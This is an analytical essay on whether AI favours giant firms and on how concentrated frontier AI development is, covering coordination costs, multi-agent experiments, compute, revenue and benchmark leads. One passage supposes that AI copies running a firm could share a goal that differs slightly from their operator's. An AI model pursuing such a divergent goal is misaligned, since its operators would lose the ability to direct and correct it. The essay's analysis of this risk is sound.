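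In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners can't gather all the knowledge they need to run an economy. Large firms face the same difficulty. Much of what matters for a decision is known only on the spot, such as which lorry is about to travel half empty or which shop has surplus stock. People often can't put such knowledge into words, and it may be out of date by the time it reaches head office. Hayek concluded that the people who have the knowledge should make the decisions, using market prices to learn about conditions elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) review his argument in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*.

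### Evidence that these costs limit firms

The size of the largest firms is weak evidence of a limit on how large organisations can grow. Canbäck reported in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* that, around 2000, no American business had more than a million employees or more than ten levels of hierarchy. Walmart now has about two million employees, so a million was not a fixed limit. A firm may also stop growing because it runs out of customers.

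Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied Indian textile firms whose owners rarely gave real authority to anyone outside the family, partly because they feared theft. The number of male relatives available to help run a firm predicted its size better than the quality of its management did. These firms seem to have stopped growing when their owners ran out of people they could trust.

George Baker and Thomas Hubbard found that both of Coase's costs mattered when American trucking companies began installing on-board computers in the late 1980s. Some features recorded how drivers drove, which made employees easier to supervise, so companies with goods to move became more likely to use their own trucks and drivers. Other features showed dispatchers where each truck was, which helped them find loads for trucks that would otherwise return empty. This made companies more likely to hire outside carriers,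 which could combine loads from many customers.

### Wei Dai's argument

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai applied this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Dai began with existing advantages of scale, such as network effects and the spreading of fixed costs, and added one that comes from merging monopolies in different industries.

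Suppose one monopolist makes engines at no cost, and another builds each engine into a boat with no other costs. Buyers would take 100 boats if they were free, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. The engine maker's most profitable price is $50. The boat builder then charges $75 and sells 25 boats, and the two firms earn $1,875 between them. If they merge, the boat division gets engines at cost, which here is zero. The merged firm charges $50, sells 50 boats and earns $2,500, so both the owners and the buyers gain.

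Dai's second step is that human firms can't collect all such gains, because the costs of coordinating people rise faster than the number of people. The third is that many of these costs come from differences in values. If every worker in a company were a copy of one AI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, nobody would need to monitor the workers or pay them bonuses, and the copies could trust information from each other. Companies could then grow much bigger, and Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of a single AI shouldn't run the whole economy.

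Finally, Dai thought it plausible that some governments would foresee this, nationalise their productive resources and put one AI in charge of them. Countries that refused to do the same would fall behind unless they had some other advantage.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made parts of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that an AI system could avoid much of the inefficiency of human organisations because its parts need not have preferences of their own. It would also have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire. That would weaken one way rivals have learned from leaders, as General Motors did when it hired William Knudsen from Ford. But a thief who copied an AI firm's software would get its whole workforce at once. *Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, also raises the possibility that advanced AI could work out competitors' secrets, which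 would make leads harder to protect.

Carl Shulman (2010) had made a similar case in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, about software copies of individual human brains. He used "superorganism" for a group of related copies that are each willing to be deleted to further the group's aims. Such a group could save a copy of a worker at her most alert, run it for an hour on a task, delete it and start again from the saved version. Copies would never work while tired or last long enough for their loyalties to drift. Shulman argued that in a competitive market, even a modest productivity advantage would let such groups outbid individuals for computing power.

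### Costs that shared goals do not remove

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the argument compelling for AIs that reliably do what their operator intends, but he doubted that differences in values were the main problem in large companies. When he worked in them, his aims did not conflict with the company's, but its plan was too large and complicated for him to understand. He thought explaining such a plan fully to loyal AI workers might also take a lot of effort.

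Dai replied that a company of loyal workers could run each division like a separate firm, an arrangement he took from the economist Robin Hanson. The chief executive would step in only on the rare occasions when coordination would help, for example to make the engine division sell to the boat division at cost. A merged company would then do at least as well as its parts had done separately, however hard it was to communicate.

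Oliver Williamson considered the same idea for human firms in 1985, calling it "selective intervention", and explained why it fails. Head office can't credibly promise to intervene only when it helps. Division managers expect it to meddle or to take their profits, so they put in less effort than independent owners would, and they lobby for favours. Loyal AIs would have no reason to do either, so the proposal is much stronger for Dai's companies than for existing ones.

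Shah's next objection was that the divisions would no longer compete with outside firms, and would survive or fail together. Dai answered that each could keep its own accounts, so the company could close any that lost money without helping the others. That works as long as there is something to compare a division with, but Shah had been imagining that each one would become a monopoly in its field. An engine division with no rivals may look profitable because it charges the other divisions high prices, and head office has no outside price to compare those with. By the end of the exchange Shah thought conflicts of interest mattered considerably more than the other costs, though he still expected some of those to remain.

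Hanson was more sceptical. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he pointed out that evolution and human institutions have produced a lot of shared loyalty in small groups, such as teams and firms, but much less in nations. He also argued that people with identical values can still coordinate badly. Copies adapt to the jobs they specialise in, and there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned or to stop their values from drifting apart. If a company instead kept returning to one standard copy, that copy might be worse at each job than a specialist. Property rights, contracts and trade already deliver many of the gains from coordination, so Hanson expected organisations of copied minds to be somewhat larger than today's but saw no reason for them to take over a civilisation.

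Dai thought AGI could avoid the trade-off between specialised skill and shared values, because an AI's copies could probably specialise and still keep the same goals. But he was still somewhat unsure about the rest of Hanson's objection. He had asked Hanson what else makes coordination hard and had not received an answer.

### What happens when AI agents work together

Experiments with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, provide some evidence on this question. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a lead agent directing several helpers did 90 per cent better than a single agent on the company's internal test of research tasks. But teams typically processed almost four times as much text as single agents. In a public test of web research, the amount of text processed explained about 80 per cent of the differences in performance, so much of the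 team's advantage may have come from processing more text.

A fairer comparison gives the single agent and the team the same budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) did this for 180 combinations of model, task and form of organisation. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, teams with a coordinator did 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. The number of rounds of reasoning rose roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team would roughly triple the rounds it needed. Dai expected AI to avoid this kind of growth, in which the work of coordination rises faster than headcount.

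In *CooperBench* (2026), researchers asked two coding agents to add different features to the same program. On average, pairs succeeded about 30 per cent less often than one agent that did both jobs. The agents misjudged what their partners were doing and failed to keep to what they had agreed. Mert Cemri and colleagues, whose study Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite, examined failures in several popular multi-agent systems. They traced about a third of the failures to agents misunderstanding or ignoring one another, or withholding information.

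The coding agents had no conflict of interest, since both were supposed to make the same program work, so these results support Shah and Hanson's claim that agents with a common goal can still coordinate badly. They don't show how much bad coordination will limit teams in future, because the teams were small and used models from 2025, which are much less capable than today's. In Kim and colleagues' tests, teams tended to bring little or no benefit once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. As models improve, one agent may take over many jobs that now need a team, which would let a firm do more work with fewer handovers.

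Copies have another weakness in that they tend to make the same mistakes. Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn in *An Economy of AI Agents* that such errors may not cancel out. If a firm averages n estimates whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the average is only as accurate as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With ρ at 0.2, ten copies are worth about 3.6 independent advisers, and a thousand are worth just under five. A company run by copies of one AI could therefore carry out a decision very consistently and still have little protection against the decision being wrong.

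Two copies of the same AI may also have different goals. Two companies could give the same model opposite instructions, one to buy at a low price and the other to sell at a high price, and each copy would presumably bargain for its own side. Hadfield and Koh report that language models cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They also report that the models failed to coordinate in a game where the players wanted to agree on one of two options but each preferred a different one.

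Dai's argument holds only if the copies share the operator's goal. Developers can't yet be sure that they will, because nobody can completely specify what an AI should do, just as nobody can write a contract that covers every contingency, as Hadfield and Koh explain. If the copies' shared goal differed even slightly from the operator's, the firm would have replaced thousands of small conflicts of interest with a single very large one.

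### Whether AI favours large firms or small ones

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He considered the essay only 25 per cent likely to be roughly right. In his scenario, the copies review every piece of code and answer every customer, then pass what they learn back to a central AI. The company could also copy whole teams that had worked well together. Human firms can't copy themselves like this. Patel, following the writer Gwern Branwen, gives this as a reason why excellent companies don't take over every market.

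Patel expects firms to become much larger, but doesn't think one giant firm is inevitable. A company's internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses provide in a market economy. If a firm grew so large that it bought mainly from itself, it could follow a bad plan for a long time. Shah has the same worry on a smaller scale, about divisions without competitors.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make the case for centralisation more formally. In their model, headquarters and N local managers, of cafés for example, each decide how much effort to invest. Whoever owns a café has more to gain from improving it. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the return on a manager's effort by λ, but headquarters can process information from only K cafés. A manager working alone would get a fraction α of the return available in partnership with headquarters. Central ownership is certain to be more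 efficient if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

If there are 100 cafés, α is 0.2 and headquarters can process only ten cafés, coordination would have to multiply returns by 12. If AI lets headquarters process all 100, the required factor falls to just over 1.2. AI also turns local knowledge into data that headquarters can collect, which weakens Hayek's objection.

The drop from 12 to 1.2 is probably exaggerated. The model assumes that when headquarters owns a café whose information it can't process, the manager gets no return on any effort. Real head offices let such branches run themselves and pay a bonus for good results. Central ownership therefore worked better before AI than the formula implies, so AI makes less difference.

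Large retailers were centralising long before modern AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies in the 1980s gave shop managers instructions on when to mix dough and hand out free samples. But the broader evidence on how information technology affects firm size is mixed. In 1994 Brynjolfsson and three co-authors found that industries that invested in computers later had smaller firms, while in 2023 he and two others found that firms that invested heavily in information technology grew larger, mainly in sales rather than number of employees.

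If AI does favour large firms, the change could come abruptly. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling coordination costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms operating across many industries. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 lines of business, and any two of them under one owner gain $10 by sharing skills but cost $11 to coordinate. Every line stays separate. If the cost falls to $9, all 4,950 pairs become worth combining at once. Real businesses differ in how much they gain from sharing, so the change would be more gradual.

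The economist Avi Goldfarb replied to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that AI could have the opposite effect. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that much valuable knowledge is at headquarters. Local café owners pay to join a chain partly for its expertise in marketing and supply, and an independent owner with a good AI might not need to. Goldfarb also cites an experiment in which individuals working with AI matched teams working without it on an innovation task. If one person can do the work of a team, fewer people need to join large organisations.

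AI may also reduce the cost of using markets. Agents can search thousands of suppliers and negotiate with them all at once. Hadfield and Koh add that agents may be able to read each other's code before making a deal. An agent programmed to cooperate only with exact copies of itself can safely cooperate with a copy, even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because it can see any change to the code that would let the other cheat. Two companies could then trust each other's agents without merging. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes a possible market in which research agents from different organisations pay one another for resources, and urges people to design the rules of such markets before they develop by accident.

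Dai gives good reason to expect AI to cut the cost of managing, and Goldfarb to expect it to cut the cost of buying, but nobody has measured which will fall further. The cost of managing seems more likely to, because a firm can choose its own AI workers' goals and see all their records, but can't do either for a supplier's AI workers. Even if Goldfarb is right about the number of firms, power could become concentrated. Millions of small sellers on Amazon's marketplace make their own decisions, yet all depend on Amazon. Thousands of one-person companies that rented the same AI would depend on its developer in the same way. Goldfarb accepts that his forecast requires several competing models.

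### Whether law or competition between countries would decide

Shah thought existing institutions would stop companies from becoming too powerful. Dai pointed out that American law bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly, which might not cover mergers between monopolies in different industries. Courts have sometimes applied the law more broadly. In 1967 the Supreme Court made Procter & Gamble, which sold no bleach, give up the bleach maker Clorox, partly because Procter & Gamble might have entered the bleach market itself. A bigger gap is that merger law applies only to acquisitions, and a company that could copy its best workers into a new industry wouldn't need to buy another company.

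Dai expected competition between countries to relax the laws that limit the size of companies. Governments set these limits partly because monopolies are inefficient, so if giant AI-run companies were more efficient, countries that allowed them would gain an advantage. He recalled that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to outperform market economies. He acknowledged that this example is also a reason to be cautious about such predictions, because the theory that favoured planning turned out to be wrong.

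Shah asked what countries were competing for, since an inefficient firm goes bankrupt but an inefficient country usually survives. He agreed that military competition would create pressure. Shulman had described an extreme case in which a state of superorganisms could accept losing 90 per cent of its members in a war because it could quickly replace them from saved copies, whereas a state of ordinary individuals could not. Dai added that leaders and voters also want prestige and diplomatic influence, and that a slower-growing country would have less and less say in what happened to the world.

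The strength of this pressure would depend on the size of the efficiency gain. If central control by AI added one percentage point to a country's annual growth, the country would take about 70 years to double in size relative to its rivals, long enough for them to copy it or for its own government to change course. If it added ten points, the doubling would take about seven years. Dai noted that authoritarian states would tend to centralise for political reasons, even without an economic one. Shah worried most about a stable authoritarian regime, because a government whose workers, officials and police were all loyal AIs would no longer need its people's cooperation.

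## Whether scale is concentrating AI development

Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable AI models, have nearly every advantage of scale found in other industries. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each had the best model at some point since 2023, while Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) have spent billions trying to catch them. Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the developers' need for computing power, data and talent creates significant economies of scale and scope, which may concentrate the market in future. An economy of scope is a saving from making several products together, as when one model both writes code and answers legal questions.

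When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model and OpenAI had most of the market. By November 2024, 20 months after GPT-4's release, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a popular ranking based on users' votes between pairs of answers. OpenAI had also improved its models and still ranked first, but its best model had only about a 55 per cent chance of beating Google's best on a given request.

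xAI was already third, 17 months after its founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign of how contestable the market was for anyone willing to spend enough. That depends on how much of the spending an entrant can get back, and xAI has since recovered some. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first large data centre and part of its second, for up to $15 billion a year. Chips keep their value to other developers, but money spent on failed experiments and researchers' salaries is sunk.

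### What a larger developer gains

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research, including training, and running models for users. Suppose each half costs $50 per user. A rival with half as many users and the same research bill would pay $100 per user for research and $50 for running the models, which is 50 per cent more per user than OpenAI.

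As the market has grown, however, developers have spent more on research to build better models, as Sutton's theory of research spending predicts. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the generative AI market in 2023, and by August 2026 another estimate put it near $200 billion a year. If the cost of entry had stayed the same, the entry formula given earlier would allow about eight times as many firms, but the same three or four developers still lead.

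Epoch AI has also argued that computing power itself has increasing returns, because a developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as it likes. Let T be the computing power spent on training and I the computing power spent on running the model. The argument makes two assumptions:

- Running twice as many copies produces twice as much output, so output is g(T)·I for some function g.
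- A developer can divide T by any factor x and still get the same output if it multiplies I by x^c.

If x equals T, training shrinks to one unit and running grows to I·T^c, with output unchanged. Output is therefore proportional to

I·T^c.

Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling both kinds of computing power quadruples output, because the developer gets twice as many copies and each is twice as productive. If two developers have 60 and 40 units of computing power and divide them in the same proportions, the larger one produces 2.25 times as much and accounts for 69 per cent of their combined output.

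The trade-off usually works only over a few powers of ten, and for any given task, more training probably stops improving a model at some point. Extra output also lowers the price. Most important for rivals, T is an internal advantage only if they cannot use the model. If both developers could run the same freely available model, T would be the same for both and their outputs would return to 60 and 40.

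Data from users is a less convincing source of advantage. OpenAI has around a billion users, yet Anthropic has caught up with it despite having far fewer consumers. User data could still matter, because Anthropic sells heavily to programmers, and records of long programming jobs may improve a model more than ordinary conversations do.

A rich developer can also concentrate know-how by hiring top researchers. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg offered some of them enormous pay packages to join Meta. But researchers take their knowledge with them when they leave, so hiring also spreads know-how. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, founded xAI.

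The newest advantage comes from using AI to develop AI. METR, an independent evaluation group, examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). According to a summary by Globaia, METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, mainly by helping human researchers.

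In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (November 2026), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested a different cause for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and agents were not yet good enough to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's later acceleration was about the same size, so it may have come from the same improvement, made a year later. That would be evidence that followers can copy a leader's method, rather than that the best model helps its owner pull ahead. Rivals can also rent a model once it is on sale, so a developer has exclusive use only of models it has not released.

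### Concentration from models to chip-making machines

Akimitsu calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, for each stage of the AI supply chain as of July 2026. A market with an HHI above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

| Layer | HHI | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 1,149 | 19% (largest provider) |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 63% (three largest companies) |
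| Chip-design software | 2,030 | 74% (three largest companies) |
| Fast memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 57% (largest company) |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 90% (TSMC) |
| Most advanced lithography | About 10,000 | 100% (ASML) |

Lithography, which prints circuits on chips, and packaging, which joins processors and memory into a working AI chip, both look like winner-take-all businesses. But the dominant companies, ASML in lithography and Taiwan's TSMC in packaging, don't develop frontier models, and as long as both sell to competing customers, their dominance doesn't determine which developer wins. The market for the AI chips themselves is less concentrated. Nvidia supplies about 86 per cent of them, but Google and Amazon design their own, and Anthropic relies heavily on chips from both.

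Prices also suggest that market power lies closer to the hardware. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026 because developers wanted more than the industry could supply. Over the same period, the price of any given level of AI capability fell, as it had in earlier years.

The figure for model usage is the least reliable in the table. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many models. People who choose such a service are unusually willing to switch between models, and many large companies buy directly from developers. Chinese models that anyone can download accounted for about 66 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic. Yet Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

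Revenue suggests a more concentrated market. In August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had annualized revenue of about $65 billion and $40 billion, or 32 and 20 per cent of an industry total near $200 billion. Those two shares alone contribute about 1,450 to the HHI. Narrower markets can be more concentrated. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) puts Anthropic's share of what businesses spend on building language models into their own software at 55 per cent, which alone adds 3,025 to that market's HHI. The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, so it deserves some caution.

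Many firms develop frontier models, but nearly all of them are in China or the United States, so development is more concentrated by country than by firm. Akimitsu reports an HHI of only about 490 across developers in 2025, based on the number of frontier models each released. Across countries, the index rose from about 3,000 in 2023 to 5,500 in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only 23 models. Chinese developers released 79 of the 164 models in 2025, and American developers released 68.

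### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63 per cent of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71 per cent in late 2025. Ownership became more concentrated, with the ratio of the five companies' computing power to everyone else's rising by about 44 per cent in under two years. But the estimate leaves out some chip owners, and it doesn't show any one of the five pulling ahead of the other four.

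The companies that own AI chips are also not always the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few and rent from the cloud companies. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but roughly half of that goes to its cloud business, and its search and advertising systems need some of the rest. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power each developer used in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

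| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The best estimates give an HHI of about 2,200 among these five, roughly what it would be if four or five developers used equal amounts of computing power. OpenAI's lead over Google is well within the margin of error. Together, the five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, with the rest going to smaller developers and other kinds of AI, such as social media recommendation systems.

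OpenAI and Anthropic are increasing their share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. In a deliberately naive illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's supply and reach about 80 per cent within five years if those growth rates continue. Well before then, they would run short of chips to rent and could keep growing that fast only if the world built chips faster.

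Even that outcome would leave two large developers, and the smaller one has been catching up. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* compares this rate with about 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

### Revenue and growth

After each company reached $1 billion in yearly revenue, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year and OpenAI's grew 3.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic could surpass OpenAI* (early 2026). The next table gives run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year. Most come from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025 are inferred from the two companies' combined total, and the November figures come from *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*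 (Parekh, 2026).

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | About $6 billion | 14% |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | About $21 billion | 30% |
| Summer 2026 | $65 billion | Over $40 billion | 62% |
| November 2026 | $81 billion | About $70 billion | 54% |

Anthropic, the smaller company, grew ninefold in 2025 while OpenAI grew 3.5-fold, which is hard to reconcile with a strong advantage of size. Under the growth law, Anthropic's k had to be about twice OpenAI's to produce this result if p was 1.1, and more than seven times as high if p was 2. Anthropic did have a better product for programmers, but a sevenfold difference in k seems implausible.

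By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI, and the two were growing at about the same percentage rate. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). Pejic puts OpenAI's quarterly revenue at about $10 billion and its growth at roughly 50%. This is consistent with proportional growth, although one quarter is very little evidence.

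Anthropic's growth has also slowed as it has become larger. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, calculates that the company's revenue rose by 141 per cent in the second quarter and 45 per cent in the third, and that the third-quarter increase was also smaller in dollars. A shortage of computing power or a temporary lull in demand could explain the slowdown just as well as a limit on the company's size.

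A small developer can outgrow a large one partly because both get most of their money from investors and don't have to rely on reinvesting profits. This weakens the usual link between size and growth, but a new link could form if investors come to favour the leader. Anthropic raised $107 billion around its stock-market debut in 2026. Pejic argues that OpenAI, whose third-quarter operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, would now struggle to raise money on similar terms.

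Google may be as large a competitor as either, but it doesn't report separate revenue for its models because it sells much of its AI as part of its office software and cloud services. Commentators disagree about which companies are ahead. In late November Parekh described a two-company race between Anthropic and OpenAI, and eight days later Pejic named Anthropic and Google instead.

### How far the best model is ahead

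The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests of AI models into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D. A model's expected result on a test rises with C − D and is 50 per cent when C equals D. This lets researchers compare two models that were not run on all the same tests, if a single number fairly summarises what a model can do.

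The first three rows below use scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The revenue column covers only OpenAI and Anthropic because Google's figures are not available.

| Date | Highest score | Next developer's best | Gap | More revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | OpenAI, 125.8 | Anthropic, 119.2 | 6.6 | OpenAI |
| End of 2024 | OpenAI, 142.3 | Anthropic, 134.1 | 8.2 | OpenAI |
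| End of 2025 | Google, 154.0 | OpenAI, 152.0 | 2.0 | OpenAI |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, about 174 | OpenAI, about 174 | About 0 | Anthropic |

The gap between the leader and the runner-up has shrunk, but the early scores are imprecise. GPT-4's 90 per cent range is 115 to 133. The undated score for Claude Instant, Anthropic's cheaper model, suggests that it was the runner-up in 2023, in which case the gap that year was only about 4 points.

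The time rivals take to catch up is easier to interpret. Competitors took nearly a year to pass GPT-4's score, under four months to pass OpenAI o1's and a little over three months to pass GPT-5's. The top position moved from one developer to another four times in 2024 and three times in 2025. Some of the new leaders were ahead by less than the margin of error, but a developer that was steadily pulling away would not have been overtaken so often.

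A single score also hides differences between fields. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that OpenAI's model led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 in September 2026, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split two months later, when OpenAI's newest model came first across eleven fields but did badly at software engineering. Customers who need several kinds of work therefore have a reason to use more than one developer's models.

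### How followers catch up

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run those models without paying the developer. On the ECI, the first open-weight model to pass GPT-4 came 16 months after it, and the first to pass o1 came seven months after it. The lag was only about three months in July 2025, but no better open-weight model appeared during the rest of the year, and by December the lag had grown to eight months.

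A leader can earn a great deal in eight months, but a free model of last year's quality limits what anyone can charge for that quality today. Korinek and Vipra point out that Meta gave its model away when the company was too far behind to sell it, so competition had in effect pushed the price to zero.

Rivals can also learn from a model whose weights are secret by training their own model to imitate its answers, which is called distillation. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University used 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model to train a small open model called Alpaca, for less than $600. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of the Chinese developer DeepSeek doing something similar. But Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained by distillation picked up the original's style much better than its knowledge. A developer that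 relies only on distillation also has to wait for the leader to release a model.

Price cuts shorten the time in which a leader can profit from any one model, so a model doesn't bring in lasting profits the way a railway can. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92 per cent in less than 20 months. More recently, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. Astra had led the ECI two months before Sol's release.

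New training methods spread too, through publications, departing staff and educated guesses. A method that every developer knows may still help the largest developers most. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Switching to it from an older design was equivalent to a sixfold increase in computing power at 10^15 calculations and a 28-fold increase at 10^17.

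If that pattern continued, a developer with ten times a rival's computing power would gain about twice as much from the same published idea. The effect would be modest among the five developers in the table. OpenAI, with nearly three times xAI's computing power, would gain about 40 per cent more. A university laboratory with a ten-thousandth of OpenAI's computing power would fall far behind, even if OpenAI published everything.

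### Whether computing power decides the race

At the end of 2025, the three developers with the most computing power also had the three highest scores on the ECI, although Google and OpenAI were in the opposite order. Below the top three, more computing power did not reliably mean a higher score. Meta probably had about 60 per cent more computing power than xAI, but its best measured model scored 133, against 147 for xAI's. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, three Chinese developers outside the five, all had models near 145. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Meta, because its score is from April 2025, before it rebuilt its AI group. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Meta as one of only three companies with models that no rival beat on both cost and score.

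In 2026, taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reported that OpenAI was promoting its computing power as an advantage. Within months Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI, and by November the two companies' best models performed equally well.

In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent growth in capability. He also wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, because the claim covers only "most" models. Even so,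 outsiders had generally assumed higher figures.

That number is small. If an H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second in training, Anthropic's 1.19 million chips could complete 10^26 calculations in about two and a half days. A developer with 100,000 chips could do it in a month for about $200 million, if each chip rents for $3 an hour. Dozens of companies could afford that. If they also knew Anthropic's methods, the fixed cost of training would keep very few of them out.

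Finding new training methods takes a lot of computing power, which Kaplan called "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development computing power on experiments rather than on the final training of the models it released. A developer needs a moderate amount of computing power to train a good model once it knows how, but a very large amount to discover how before its rivals do.

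The value of a lead in computing power depends on how quickly algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, OpenAI's 46 per cent advantage over Anthropic at the end of 2025 was worth between two and three months of progress, and its advantage over xAI about seven months. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the computing power needed to match an existing model falls much faster, perhaps 60-fold a year, though the estimate leaves out proprietary models whose computing power is unknown. At that rate, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic would have been worth about a month.

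These conversions treat algorithmic progress as reaching every developer at the same time. But a developer that keeps its discoveries secret for long enough could turn more computing power for experiments into better algorithms, more revenue and then still more computing power. Secrecy may therefore affect future concentration more than the size of any data centre does.

### Models that outsiders cannot see

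Public rankings cover only released models. A developer might be using a much better one internally, either because it is still testing the model or because it wants to keep the advantage for its own research. The 90 per cent ranges on the ECI don't account for this.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave outsiders a rare look at such models, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions are a small piece of evidence about spillovers, since Anthropic would have little reason to hide methods that rivals already had or couldn't use.

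Developers have begun to disclose more. OpenAI and then Anthropic published how their models' pretraining loss has fallen over time. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan notes that this measure leaves out the later stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so it cannot show which developer is ahead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers also report how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their computing power. These figures would be most useful if every developer reported them in the same way.

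Until that happens, a developer could have a substantial hidden lead even though public scores were level in November 2026. The highest ECI score rose by about 20 points in the preceding year, so an unreleased model six months ahead would lead by about 10 points, more than any gap in the public record since 2023.

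## Whether one company or country could outgrow the rest of the world

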